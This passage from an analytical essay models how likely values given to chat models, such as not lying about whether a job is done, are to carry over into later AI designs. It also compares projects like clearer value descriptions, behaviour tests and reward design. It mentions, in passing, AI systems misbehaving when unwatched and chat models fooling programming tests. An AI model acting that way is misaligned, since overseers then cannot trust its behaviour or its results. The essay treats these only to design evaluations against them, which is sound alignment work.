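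### What would have happened anyway, and what happens sooner

A value can survive without the original choice having made any difference. Suppose there is a chance b that the later builders would have given their system the same value even if nobody had chosen it for chat models, and that this is independent of whether the inheritance routes work. The value is then present with probability 1 − (1 − S)(1 − b) if someone made the earlier choice, and with probability b if no one did. Subtracting one from the other gives the choice's effect:

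effect on the chance of having the value = S · (1 − b)

Every customer wants an AI that doesn't lie to its owner about whether a job is done, so b for that rule might be 0.9. With a survival share S of 0.61, the early choice raises the chance by only about 6 percentage points. Few customers will ask for a rule that an AI shouldn't help to build other AIs that would break the law, so b for that rule might be 0.2. Even if its survival share were only 0.30, the early choice would raise the chance by 24 percentage points.

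In practice, b and S aren't independent, because the lack of commercial interest that makes b low also gives builders a reason to drop the value when they inherit it. Early work may be most worthwhile for values that builders would gladly accept once somebody had described them and shown that they have few drawbacks.

S(1 − b) is also an effect on probability, and whether that effect is good or bad depends on the choice, since a mistaken rule that lasts keeps doing damage. Anthropic expects some of its present thinking to look deeply wrong later, which is a reason to want parts of a constitution to remain easy to change.

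Effects before the shift belong in a separate term:

total value = value before the shift + S · (1 − b) · value of having it afterwards

Even if S were zero, an honest chat model would have given doctors, voters and governments years of better advice. For many choices, such benefits could make up most of the total, since they come sooner and are more certain.

### Work that holds up across designs

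The model can also be used to compare projects. Suppose one project produces a clearer description of honest conduct and raises the documents figure by 0.1 for all three types. Another improves the fine-tuning of a chat model and raises the weights figure by 0.1, but only for language-model descendants. The table shows how much each would add to S.

| Project and assumption | Descendant most likely | No human text most likely |
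|---|---|---|
| Clearer description, independent routes | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Better fine-tuning, independent routes | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Clearer description, complete overlap | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Better fine-tuning, complete overlap | +0.06 | +0.02 |

The clearer description adds more in three of the four cases. Fine-tuning adds more when the routes overlap completely and a descendant is likely, because it then strengthens the only route that matters. The comparison assumes that both projects can achieve a gain of 0.1 for similar effort. This may overstate what the description can achieve, because a better document would change the behaviour of an agent without language only indirectly.

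**Agreed targets** are useful for every type if they are specific enough for the builders to translate. Agreement makes the value less dependent on one company's leaders, which reduces the overlap between routes. It may not be possible on contested matters, such as when an AI should obey an order it considers wrong.

**Tests that aren't tied to chat** examine what a system does. For example, a test can check whether a simulated robot breaks a vase while nobody is watching, whether its controller is a language model, a planner or an agent trained from scratch. Testers would have to connect different inputs and outputs for each kind of controller, but could keep the same situation and standard for passing. Such tests are already useful for chat models that work with tools, though they can only detect that a value is missing.

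Reward design is essential for a system trained without human text, and it is increasingly important for language models. People who learn to build programming tests that a chat model can't fool could apply the same skill to an agent in a simulator. Reward design may therefore be the safest investment while it's unclear how future AI will be built, though the hardest part of the problem is still unsolved.

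**Training text** keeps its value as long as the later system imitates what it reads, or is judged by a chat model that does.

**Fine-tuning one model** depends most on the present paradigm, because its product is a particular set of weights. A developer may still have excellent reasons to do it, such as protecting the people who use that model now. The work would last longer if the developer kept a separate record of each situation in the training data, what the assistant should do there and why. A later team could then reuse the situations without the conversations.
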